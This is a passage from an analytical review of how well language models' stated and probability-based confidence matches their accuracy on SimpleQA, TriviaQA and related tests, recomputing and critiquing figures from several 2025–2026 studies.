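| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 |

The correction fixed the values attached to the labels, but it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones that the model had put in the same class, or reverse the order when a wrong answer was rated above a right one. Merging classes can turn some misordered pairs into ties, which might change the AUROC slightly, but it adds no information about individual answers.

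A very low ECE is also easy to achieve without using the ratings. If every answer were given a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy on the calibration questions, the ECE on the test questions would be the difference in accuracy between the two sets. That difference is typically less than 0.02, so Gemma's ECE of 0.018 is no better than this method would achieve, even though the method's AUROC would be 0.5.

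For the same reason, the isotonic figures don't show that stated confidence is better than calibrated confidence, although each is lower than the same model's ECE after temperature scaling. Isotonic calibration can adjust up to ten values separately, while temperature scaling adjusts only one. A fair comparison would apply the same correction to both kinds of confidence.

### Figures that disagree

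Kumaran and colleagues report a second set of ECEs and AUROCs alongside each scaling temperature. The AUROCs in this set are much higher than in the first.

| Model | ECE reported with the temperature | ECE on test questions | AUROC reported with the temperature | AUROC on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.81 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.046 | 0.037 | 0.90 | 0.746 |
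| DeepSeek 671B | 0.0065 | 0.107 | 0.83 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.89 | 0.703 |

The difference matters because an AUROC of 0.90 would make GPT-4o's confidence a very good guide to which answers are wrong. It would also be well above 0.80, the AUROC GPT-4o would get if its confidence perfectly separated recalled answers from guesses.

The first set seems to come from the 1,000 calibration questions, while the supplementary table uses the 1,000 test questions. That alone is unlikely to explain the gap. With samples of this size, chance would typically change GPT-4o's AUROC by about 0.02, but it differs by 0.15, and the other models' AUROCs differ by 0.15 to 0.19 in the same direction. To produce differences this large, the calibration questions would have to be quite different from the test questions, but both sets come from the same converted benchmark.

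More plausibly, the two AUROCs measure different things, and the higher ones may compare options instead of answers. Each question has one correct option and three wrong ones, and a program could treat all four probabilities as separate predictions. The AUROC would then be the chance that a correct option has a higher probability than a wrong one, whether or not the model chose either of them. This is a much easier test, because the model has already rejected most of the wrong options.

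A rough calculation shows whether this could produce the higher figures. GPT-4o chose the correct option 63.7% of the time, and it chose any particular wrong option 12.1% of the time on average. Assume that chosen options always have higher probabilities than unchosen ones. Let *u* be the chance that an unchosen correct option has a higher probability than an unchosen wrong one. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=0.637\times0.879+0.637\times0.121\times0.746+0.363\times0.879\times u$$

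The first term covers pairs of a chosen correct option and an unchosen wrong one. The second covers pairs in which the model chose both options, and uses the AUROC from the test questions. If *u* is between 0.5 and 1, the result is between 0.78 and 0.94, which includes the reported 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.71 to 0.90 for Gemma, 0.80 to 0.94 for DeepSeek and 0.79 to 0.94 for Qwen, and each range includes the higher figure for that model. The ranges are wide, so this is only a possible explanation, and it conflicts with the paper's description of AUROC as separating correct from incorrect predictions. The study's code is public and might show whether the explanation is right.

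The lower figures are safer to use because they fit that description, and because the main text gives an AUROC of 0.62 for Gemma's calibrated confidence when comparing it with the model's internal activations. Kumaran's follow-up found a similar range, from 0.62 to 0.80, for four models on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro.

DeepSeek's ECE rose from 0.0065 on the calibration set to 0.107 on the test questions. Some increase is normal, because the researchers chose the temperature to suit the calibration set, but the other three models' ECEs stayed almost the same or fell. The 0.0065 is especially odd because it is well below what even a perfectly calibrated model would usually get by chance. It could be a misprint for 0.065, or nearly all of DeepSeek's calibrated confidences could have fallen into one or two bins, where adjusting the temperature alone can make confidence match accuracy almost exactly.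 Either way, 0.107 is the better estimate of how the correction works on new questions.

The remaining inconsistencies are minor. GPT-4o's accuracy appears as both 63.7% and 63.9%, and the lowest ECE after isotonic calibration is 0.005 in the text but 0.001 in the table.

### Newer models and longer answers

Besides these four models, Kumaran and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, but they excluded it because it declined only 4% of questions when they later allowed it to. The exclusion made sense for a study of when models decline, but it leaves the baseline comparison without a model that was unusually willing to answer.

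The original four models are also old by late 2026. For the follow-up, Kumaran kept GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B and added Qwen 3 235B and the newer Gemma 4 31B, both with reasoning turned off. Accuracy on the converted SimpleQA questions ranged from 53.9% to 64.8%, so Gemma 4 did no better than the best of the original four.

The strongest current models answer far more of the questions correctly, which limits how overconfident they can be. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gets 72% of SimpleQA Verified right without seeing any options. If it could narrow the other questions down to 2.4 plausible options, as GPT-4o seemed to do, it would get about 84% right on a four-option version. Even if it were 100% confident in every answer, it would then be overconfident by only 16 points. Gemma's 0.388 therefore can't be used to predict such a model's score.

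The models were instructed to answer with a single digit, so the results mainly describe confidence without reasoning. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it gave long replies. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary models became better calibrated when told to think step by step, so the models tested here might also have been better calibrated with more room to write.

For models that reason at length, the probability of the final digit is a poor measure of confidence, because by then the reasoning has usually determined the answer. In the follow-up, Kumaran tried to avoid this problem on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking the model for its current answer. This cutoff was too early on SuperGPQA, a harder multiple-choice test, because Gemini 3 Flash had often not yet reached an answer. Its calibrated confidence had an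 AUROC of only about 0.52 at that point, compared with 0.58 after the full reasoning.

In these models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than calibrated confidence did in four of the seven combinations of model and test for which Kumaran had both measures. The clear advantage of calibrated confidence in the 2026 baseline may therefore apply only to models that answer without reasoning.

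## The same questions asked with and without answer options

The four models in the 2026 Google DeepMind study answered only the converted questions, so their results can't show what effect the answer options had. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, the source of the Hinton example, Chhikara gave the same models the same questions in both formats and concluded that answer options can greatly reduce miscalibration. Calibration error on SimpleQA fell sharply with options, but the published figures suggest that this was mainly because the models got more answers right, and that they were almost as confident as they were without options.

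### How the comparison worked

Chhikara tested nine models, all well behind the best of late 2026. Three were from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini), four were from Meta's Llama series, and the other two were Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 2,922 questions from FaVIQ, a set based on questions people had asked to find information. Some FaVIQ items come with wrong answers, so Chhikara kept only those whose answer was labelled correct.

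In the free-form version, the model gave an answer and its confidence in response to one prompt. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt also listed the correct answer and three wrong answers in random order. Both versions therefore measured stated confidence, whereas Kumaran and colleagues read raw confidence from the digit probabilities.

GPT-4o-mini wrote three foils for each question. They had to be wrong but plausible, differ from one another and match the correct answer in type, so a question about a date got three other dates. They also had to be about as specific as the correct answer, which should keep a full date from standing out among options that give only a year. All three were meant to be similar foils, in the terms used for the DeepMind conversion.

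GPT-4o-mini also graded every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Chhikara had tried letting models grade their own answers, but the smaller ones often made mistakes or tended not to mark responses as not attempted. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model, and for its own results it answered the questions, wrote the wrong options and graded the responses. However, its free-form accuracy on SimpleQA was 8.5%, almost the same as the 8.6% OpenAI had measured, so its grading was probably fairly accurate.

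### Scores in the two formats

The table shows the SimpleQA results for a large, a middling and a small model.

| Model | Accuracy, free-form | Accuracy, four options | ECE, free-form | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 55.8% | 0.760 | 0.239 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

All nine models did better with answer options, with accuracy rising by 38 to 45 percentage points and the ECE falling by 0.35 to 0.52. They also almost stopped declining questions. Gemma 2 9B declined a third of the questions in free form but only 1.8% with options, and every other model declined under 1% with options.

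Chhikara's abstract reports relative improvements, with accuracy gains of up to 460% and ECE reductions of up to 90%. The 460% is GPT-4o-mini's gain on SimpleQA, from 8.5% to 47.4%, though the results show a larger gain of 819% for Llama 3 8B. Such large gains mostly reflect low starting accuracy. If Llama 3 8B had answered the same 4.8% of questions correctly and guessed at random among four options on the rest, it would have scored about 29%, a gain of almost 500%.

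Options also made models lose some answers they had got right in free form. Chhikara counted 1,644 SimpleQA questions that GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly in free form and correctly with options, and 109 that went the other way. Chhikara reports those 109 as 6% of the questions that changed, but they are 30% of the roughly 366 questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly in free form. Llama 3 8B also lost 30% of its correct answers, while GPT-4o lost 9%. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. In other cases, a plausible wrong option may have displaced an answer that the model knew only weakly, a possibility that the simple guessing formula leaves out.

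GPT-4o's 73.4% is surprisingly high, because it scored only 63.7% on the DeepMind conversion, where two of the three foils were supposed to be easy to reject. The studies also differ in other ways: Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 questions and required the model to answer with a single digit. Still, the result suggests that the foils GPT-4o-mini wrote were less convincing than its instructions required, or that the correct answers stood out for some other reason.

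A list of options can also rule out the wrong answer a model would otherwise give. A model that is 93% sure of Geoffrey Hinton has to choose someone else if Hinton isn't listed, and he isn't in either of the published DeepMind versions of the Rosenblatt question. Chhikara's procedure also doesn't ensure that a model's own free-form error is among the wrong options. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from excluding these errors.

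### Lower confidence or higher accuracy

Overconfidence can shrink because a model becomes less confident or because it gets more answers right:

$$\Delta\,\text{overconfidence} = \Delta\,\overline{\text{conf}} - \Delta\,\text{acc}$$

The options made the model more cautious only if its average confidence fell. Chhikara doesn't report average confidence, but as with the DeepMind results, it can't exceed accuracy plus ECE. The last two columns of the next table give this limit for each model on SimpleQA.

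| Model | Rise in accuracy | Fall in ECE | Highest possible average confidence, free-form | Highest possible average confidence, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3 points | 41.3 points | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 45.0 | 44.7 | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 43.0 | 83.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1 | 52.1 | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 43.6 | 34.6 | 69.8% | 78.8% |
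| QwQ-32B | 44.1 | 42.7 | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.1 | 43.2 | 85.4% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 43.2 | 85.5% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2 | 44.9 | 85.8% | 80.1% |

When the models saw the answer options, their ECE fell by an average of 43.3 points and their accuracy rose by 41.3. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence equals their accuracy plus their ECE, and it fell by only 2 points. Six models became somewhat less confident and three became more confident. Llama 4 Scout, the least confident model in free form, may have gained as much as 9 points.

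These averages are upper limits. For weak models in free form, the true average must be close to the limit, because underconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the model's accuracy. Llama 3 8B's average confidence in free form must have been between 76% and 86%. With options, underconfidence can add more to the ECE. If it made up 0.05 of Llama 3 8B's ECE of 0.361, the model's average confidence would have been 70% instead of 80%. Average confidence could therefore have fallen by ten points or more for some models, but the rise in accuracy would still account for most of the improvement.

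Chhikara doesn't specify whether declined questions counted towards the ECE, but this matters less. If they didn't, accuracy should be calculated only on attempted questions, and the average fall in confidence becomes about 3.4 points instead of 2.

With options, the nine limits lie between 77% and 82%, although the models' accuracies range from 44% to 73%. The models seem to have stated an average confidence of roughly 80% regardless of their accuracy. If so, GPT-4o has the lowest ECE largely because its accuracy was closest to 80%. It still deserves some credit for its calibration, since an ECE of 0.037 also requires confidence and accuracy to agree within each bin.

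Comparisons between types of model have the same problem. Chhikara points out that QwQ-32B, which was not trained on human feedback, was better calibrated with answer options (ECE 0.253) than the two small Llama models that were (0.361 and 0.367). Chhikara takes this as evidence that human feedback alone doesn't guarantee good calibration, which seems fair. But QwQ-32B has four times as many parameters as the Llamas and its accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher, so more than half of the difference in ECE could come from accuracy.

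A test of whether alternatives make a model more cautious would have to keep the correct answer out of the prompt. A researcher could show the model three wrong answers, without saying whether any is right, and then ask for a free-form answer and a confidence. These options couldn't supply the correct answer, so a drop in confidence without a matching drop in accuracy would support Chhikara's interpretation.

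### Easier questions and questions about people

Answer options helped less on easier questions, where the models were less overconfident to begin with. On FaVIQ, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 81.4% and its ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.036. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 30.9% to 58.5%, and its ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.282. On TriviaQA, the easiest of the three sets, Llama 3 8B already got 67.4% of questions right without options. With options, its accuracy rose to 78.9% and its ECE fell from 0.221 to 0.113.

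In two of the 27 combinations of model and question set, calibration got worse. Both were on TriviaQA, with the strongest models.

| Model on TriviaQA | Accuracy, free-form | Accuracy, four options | ECE, free-form | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90.4% | 95.4% | 0.025 | 0.048 |

With answer options, GPT-4o got 95.55% of the questions right, so even complete certainty about every answer would have made it overconfident by only 4.45 points. Its ECE was 0.083, so at least 0.038 of that must be underconfidence. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated confidence, with the model putting too much probability on the correct answer when the question was already easy, but that can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o. The simplest reading is that its accuracy rose above its confidence. GPT-4-turbo's ECE of 0.048 is also slightly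 above what overconfidence alone could produce.

With 1,000 questions or fewer, the small increase for GPT-4o could be due to chance. But if options raise accuracy and leave confidence roughly unchanged, we would expect underconfidence on an easy test. Higher accuracy closes the large gap between confidence and accuracy on SimpleQA, but there was hardly any gap on TriviaQA, so the same change can raise accuracy above confidence.

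Chhikara also compared results by type of answer, such as a person, a date or a place, and found the most persistent calibration failures on questions about people. One possible reason is that the topic of a question often suggests a well-known name, as neural networks suggest Geoffrey Hinton, and this association may make a model confident in that name even when someone else won the prize in question. This would happen less with dates, because a topic rarely suggests a particular one. This explanation is a guess, and differences in the quality of the foils for names and dates could also contribute.

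### Considering the opposite

Chhikara's hypothesis comes from psychology, where "consider the opposite" is a technique for correcting biased judgments. After reaching a conclusion, a person deliberately looks for reasons it might be wrong. The idea is that people otherwise search their memory mostly for supporting evidence, find plenty and become too sure. Telling them to be careful or unbiased doesn't interrupt that search in the same way, because they may think they are already being fair.

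Chhikara cites two studies in which thinking about the opposite possibility reduced a bias. Lord and colleagues (1984) examined social judgment, such as how people evaluate evidence on a question where they already hold strong views. Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) examined anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Neither study was about how sure people are of their answers to factual questions, so applying the results to SimpleQA already goes beyond the evidence.

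The experiment also differs from the technique of considering the opposite, in which people have to come up with the objections themselves and aren't shown the correct answer. Chhikara's models were given a list of options that always included the correct answer, and the prompt didn't require them to give reasons against a first answer. A model that saw the options from the start might never have formed a first answer.

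The multiple-guess prompts of Tian and colleagues are a closer match, because the model supplies its own alternatives and the correct answer may not be among them. Even with these prompts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained badly calibrated on SimpleQA.

### Rating invented rivals one at a time

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also have the model produce rival answers, but they ask about each one in a separate prompt. Their method, DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence), is meant to correct for the suggestibility they had found. It discounts the model's confidence in an answer if the model would also accept many incompatible answers.

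Let $c_0$ be the model's answer, $C$ the set of rivals and $f(c)$ the confidence the model gives to a candidate when asked about it alone. The normalized confidence is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\beta},\qquad \beta=\max\Bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c\in C}f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\Bigr)$$

The two weights prevent double counting. If two rivals mean the same thing, $w_{\text{unique}}$ is about one-half for each, so together they count once. The other weight, $w_{\text{contra}}$, is near 1 for a rival that contradicts the model's answer and near 0 for one that only rewords it. Both weights come from a small language model that judges whether one statement implies or contradicts another.

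Suppose a model answers "Geoffrey Hinton" with a confidence of 0.93. Asked separately about other answers, it gives 0.60 to "Michio Sugeno", 0.60 to "Sugeno" and 0.90 to "Geoff Hinton". The two versions of Sugeno add 0.30 each and "Geoff Hinton" adds nothing, so the total is 0.93 + 0.30 + 0.30, or 1.53. Dividing 0.93 by this total gives an adjusted confidence of 0.61. If the model had given each version of Sugeno 0.05 instead, the total would be 0.98. The formula never divides by less than 1, so the confidence would stay at 0.93.

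The weights make a large difference. In a test with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, normalization gave an ECE of 0.171 with them and 0.358 without.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin find rival answers with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step instead of only one. For commercial models, which usually don't allow this, they take probable tokens that the model passed over while writing its answer and have it complete an answer from each one. If token probabilities aren't available, they ask the model for a list of candidate answers.

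One SimpleQA example asks how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of the Republic of Tunisia. The correct answer is three, but GPT-4.1 answered 17.

| Candidate | Confidence when rated alone | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 17 years (the model's answer) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Three years (correct) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 11 years | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Eight years | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Six years | 0.73 | 0.73 |
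| Four years | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Two years | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Twenty years | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 12 years | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 22 years | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 6.19 |

Dividing by the total of 6.19 lowers the confidence in 17 years from 0.85 to 0.14. The model had no good reason to believe any of these numbers, which is apparent from the total but was not from the single rating of 0.85. In the version that uses stated confidence, GPT-4.1 answered "2" with 100% confidence and then gave 100% to seven of nine other numbers, so its normalized confidence in "2" was 0.10.

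The formula assumes that the model's readiness to accept claims is equally strong for all candidates on the same question, so that division cancels it out. This is hard to check. GPT-4.1 gave 0.90 to 11 years and 0.22 to 12, perhaps because it had some real information that favored 11, or perhaps because its readiness to agree varies from one number to the next. The result also depends on how many candidates the researcher includes. A model that accepts everything will end up near 0.10 with ten candidates and near 0.20 with five, although it knows no more in the second case.

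### SimpleQA results with invented rivals

The full method also uses agreement among samples, because the candidate answer a model is most likely to write is often not the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, the two matched on only 592 of 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

The next table separates the effect of normalization from that of averaging. The first three rows use P(True) and the others use stated confidence.

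| Confidence measure on SimpleQA | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| P(True), normalized | 0.164 | 0.729 | 0.105 | 0.662 |
| P(True), normalized and averaged with agreement | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| Ten guesses rated in one prompt | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Guesses rated separately, normalized | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
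| Guesses rated separately, normalized and averaged with agreement | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

Unlike Chhikara's options, this method does not change accuracy, because the model has already given its free-form answer and the rival answers affect only its confidence in that answer. The fall in GPT-4.1's ECE after normalization therefore comes entirely from a change in confidence. If nearly all of the original error was overconfidence, average confidence must have dropped by at least 38 points. Chhikara's figures suggest a drop of about 2 points for ready-made options.

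Normalizing P(True) also improved the AUROC for both models, so it lowered confidence more for wrong answers than for correct ones. We would expect this if models rate more alternative answers as true when they have less relevant knowledge.

The rows for stated confidence show the benefit of asking about each candidate separately. Wang and Stengel-Eskin took the candidates from the ten-guess prompt, discarded the probabilities the model had given there and asked about each candidate on its own. Normalizing the new ratings cut Gemini's ECE from 0.535 to 0.208. Their explanation is that a model that sees all the candidates together can use arithmetic to make its probabilities add up to 1, which hides that it would have accepted each of them.

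The AUROC barely changed in this version, and for GPT-4.1 it fell slightly, from 0.632 to 0.607. Almost every candidate had a stated confidence of 100%, so the normalized ratings depended on little except the number of candidates. Averaging the ratings with agreement left GPT-4.1's AUROC at 0.605, well below the 0.750 for agreement alone, so using agreement without the ratings would have been a better way to pick out its wrong answers.

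Averaging didn't always help with P(True) either. For the very small Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.835 but more than doubled the ECE, from 0.084 to 0.177. Taking more samples didn't make up for not rating rivals. With Qwen3-8B, agreement among 100 samples was still less well calibrated than the combined method, which used five samples and five rivals.

### Invented rivals and ready-made options

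The question about the mufti shows how answer options can hide overconfidence that invented rivals reduce. Suppose a four-option version listed 3, 11, 12 and 17 years. GPT-4.1 rated 3 slightly above 17 when it considered them separately, so it might well choose 3. The grader would mark that correct, and a stated confidence of 85% would look reasonable. With invented rivals, the model still gives the wrong answer, 17, but its confidence falls to 0.14.

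Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method works even when one of the alternative answers the model generates is correct. GPT-4.1's own list included the correct answer, three years, but the model wasn't told that it was correct. The method only needs alternatives that contradict the model's answer and that the model rates as plausible. It can therefore be used on questions that have no answer key, whereas a ready-made list that is certain to include the correct answer requires one.

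Chhikara argues that lists of candidates are common in practice, for example when a system chooses an answer from retrieved passages. But such a list may not contain the correct answer. A model that had learned to be 80% confident whenever it was given options would then be badly overconfident again, and a test in which one option is always right can't detect this.

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the confidence of six open models in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers from a user. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers, and presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin's prompts describe both the model's answer and its rivals as "a candidate answer". In Chhikara's free-form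 format, however, a model rates an answer it has just written, while in the format with options it rates one that came from the prompt. Even the small fall in confidence that the figures suggest may therefore have nothing to do with considering alternatives.

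## How much of the overconfidence comes from the questions and how much from the model

A well-calibrated model can look badly overconfident on questions that it tends to get wrong. SimpleQA's writers could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was incorrect, so some of the overconfidence on SimpleQA could come from that rule. But a model's confidence also changes a good deal when researchers keep the questions the same and change its training or whose answer it is rating.

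### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

Suppose a model is 80% confident on every question in a large pool. It always gets the same half of the questions right, and it has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. Its accuracy is 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated. A researcher then asks every question four times and keeps those with at least one error. This removes the half that the model always gets right, along with the 13% of the other half that it happens to get right all four times. When the model answers the remaining questions again, it is still 80% confident but right only 60% of the time, so it looks overconfident by 20 points even though the model hasn't changed.

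The size of the effect depends on how much the questions differ in ways that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of being right on question *i*, its accuracy on fresh answers to the remaining questions is

$$\text{accuracy after the filter}=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i^4)}{\sum_i (1-p_i^4)}$$

The table applies this to three pools on which the model starts with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy.

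| The model's chance of being right | Questions kept | Accuracy on those kept | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 59% | 80% | 0 points |
| 100% on half, 60% on the other half | 44% | 60% | 20 points |
| 100% on four-fifths, 0% on one-fifth | 20% | 0% | 80 points |

If every question is equally hard, the filter removes many of them without making the remaining set harder, because four right answers in a row were just luck. If the model's answers never vary, the filter keeps only its errors. A model whose confidence matched $p_i$ on each question would stay calibrated in all three cases. The filter creates overconfidence only when a model is as confident on questions that are hard for it as on easy ones, so some of the overconfidence comes from the model even here.

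SimpleQA's rule may be harsher than the one in the example, because it favors questions that models answer wrongly over questions they decline to answer. Trainers could keep a question if any of the four OpenAI models guessed wrong, but had to write a new one if all four said they didn't know.

The effect is weaker for models that differ from those used to filter the questions. Suppose a second model is also 80% confident in every answer, but only three-quarters of the remaining questions are hard for it, and it always gets the rest right. Its accuracy is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1, or 70%, so it looks overconfident by 10 points instead of 20. If which questions were hard for one model were unrelated to which were hard for the other, the second model would still look calibrated.

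SimpleQA is probably somewhere in between, since the difficulty of the converted questions for GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.44 with their difficulty for Gemma 3 27B. Wei and colleagues used Claude's scores to check whether the test was hard only for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all questions right and 44.5% of those it attempted, and they concluded that the test was probably hard for leading models in general. That seems right, but a test can be hard for every model and still be especially hard for the ones used to filter its questions.

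Could selection explain all of the overconfidence? In Chhikara's free-form test, GPT-4o was right 35% of the time with a calibration error of 0.45, nearly all of it probably overconfidence. For GPT-4o to be calibrated on everything the trainers wrote, it would have to be underconfident enough on the discarded questions to cancel this out. If it always got the discarded questions right with confidence *c*, the number discarded for each one kept would be

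$$\frac{0.45}{1-c}$$

At a confidence of 80%, trainers would have thrown out a little over two questions for each one they kept. At 95%, they would have thrown out nine for each one they kept, or almost 39,000 questions. The explanation requires a confidence closer to 95%, because GPT-4o's confidence was about 80% on the questions they kept, and it tends to be more confident when it is right. Wei and colleagues don't say how many questions the trainers discarded, but nine out of ten seems too many.

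### The same dispute about human quiz questions

Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about how much of people's overconfidence comes from the questions they are asked. Experiments had often found people overconfident on general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities is larger. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that much of this came from how researchers picked the questions. In their theory, people answer using cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and are as confident as the cue has been reliable in their experience. If the cue works for 80% of city pairs, people are right to be 80% confident on pairs drawn at random. But researchers looking for interesting questions tend to pick pairs for which the cue fails. In the paper's experiments, people were overconfident on a conventional set of quiz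 questions but not on randomly drawn pairs of German cities. Juslin (1994) found a similar contrast between questions that people had picked as good tests of knowledge and questions drawn at random.

The Rosenblatt question shows how this could work on SimpleQA. A model asked to name the winner of a neural network prize will often be right if it picks the most famous person in the field. Geoffrey Hinton received the award in 2014, and a question about that year might well have drawn four correct responses, in which case the trainer would have had to replace it. Hinton didn't win in 2010, and the question about that year stayed in the test.

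Other psychologists found that random sampling didn't remove overconfidence entirely. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, asked about randomly drawn pairs of American states and still found people overconfident, particularly on subjects where they had strong impressions but little knowledge. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, also sampled questions at random. They found modest overconfidence when people chose between two answers, but a great deal when people gave a range they were fairly sure contained the right number.

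Nobody has a list of all the facts a language model might be asked about, so there is no obvious way to draw a random sample of factual questions. The closest to one in Chhikara's study is FaVIQ, because people asked its questions to find something out rather than to make GPT models fail. If GPT-4o's calibration error of 0.315 on FaVIQ was mostly overconfidence, the model was overconfident by about 30 percentage points on questions that hadn't gone through SimpleQA's filter.

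### Hard tests and easy tests

People also tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, following a plan they had registered in advance. Across their tests, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but this 9-point gap varied widely between tests. The table gives GPT-4o's results on four of them.

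| Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96.9% | 92.0% | −4.9 points |
| SAT (reading comprehension) | 93.1% | 79.4% | −13.7 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 85.3% | 93.3% | +8.0 points |
| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 36.1% | 85.6% | +49.5 points |

The logic puzzles come from a law school admission exam, so nobody chose them for being hard for language models. GPT-4o was still about as overconfident on them as on free-form SimpleQA. The analysis covers only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the researchers excluded any question that one of the models failed to answer in a usable format, but a 50-point gap between confidence and accuracy is far too large to be chance.

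OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 96.5% of the same puzzles right with an average confidence of 81.5%. It was underconfident by 15 points on questions where GPT-4o seemed far too confident. Although the puzzles were hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3, the two models' confidence differed by only 4 points.

To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues made a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and current minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability that each guess is close enough, so researchers can measure difficulty without relying on the model's errors. If they defined "hard" questions as those a model got wrong, accuracy on them would be zero by definition, and any confidence would count as overconfidence.

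When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of success was 9.6%. When it could be off by 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points, while the chance of success rose by 82. Some models had evidently memorized the life tables, but the pattern also held in the roughly 4,200 responses that showed no sign of memorization.

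Michael and colleagues think that the hard-easy effect arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose a model is right on a share *m* of questions overall and has only a rough sense of which ones are harder. Its confidence on a group of questions with accuracy *a* will then move only part of the way from *m* towards *a*:

$$c=m+\beta(a-m),\qquad c-a=(1-\beta)(m-a)$$

Here *β* is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely confidence follows difficulty. If *m* is 70% and *β* is 0.5, the model is overconfident by 20 points on questions it gets right 30% of the time and underconfident by 10 points on questions it gets right 90% of the time. Averaged over all questions, its confidence equals its accuracy.

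A line through the two LifeEval results has a *β* of about 0.56 and crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%. At GPT-4o's free-form SimpleQA accuracy of 35%, the line predicts a confidence of about 49%, but its actual confidence was around 80%. One reason could be that each LifeEval question includes how close the guess has to be, which indicates how hard the question is. In SimpleQA, a question about an obscure award looks much like one about a famous award. GPT-4o's confidence in Chhikara's free-form tests was at most 97% on TriviaQA, 88% on FaVIQ and 80% on SimpleQA, while its accuracy fell from 90% to 56% to 35%. If the true averages were near those limits, confidence fell by only about 3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy.

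The formula also needs an average that confidence is pulled towards. On those three tests, that average would have to be close to 100%, because GPT-4o doesn't appear to have been clearly underconfident on any of them. Models may learn how confident to sound from text in which most statements are true. Or something in their training may raise their confidence everywhere, in which case noise explains why overconfidence grows on hard tests but not why it also occurs on moderately difficult ones.

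Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in four reasoning models. Across five tests, including free-form SimpleQA, each model's calibration error rose as its accuracy fell. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking the correlation was −1 after rounding, as we would expect if a model had nearly the same confidence on every test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the weakest correlation, −0.69, and was the best calibrated of the four. Each correlation rests on only five points, but they suggest that some models adjust their confidence to difficulty better than others.

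### Instruction tuning

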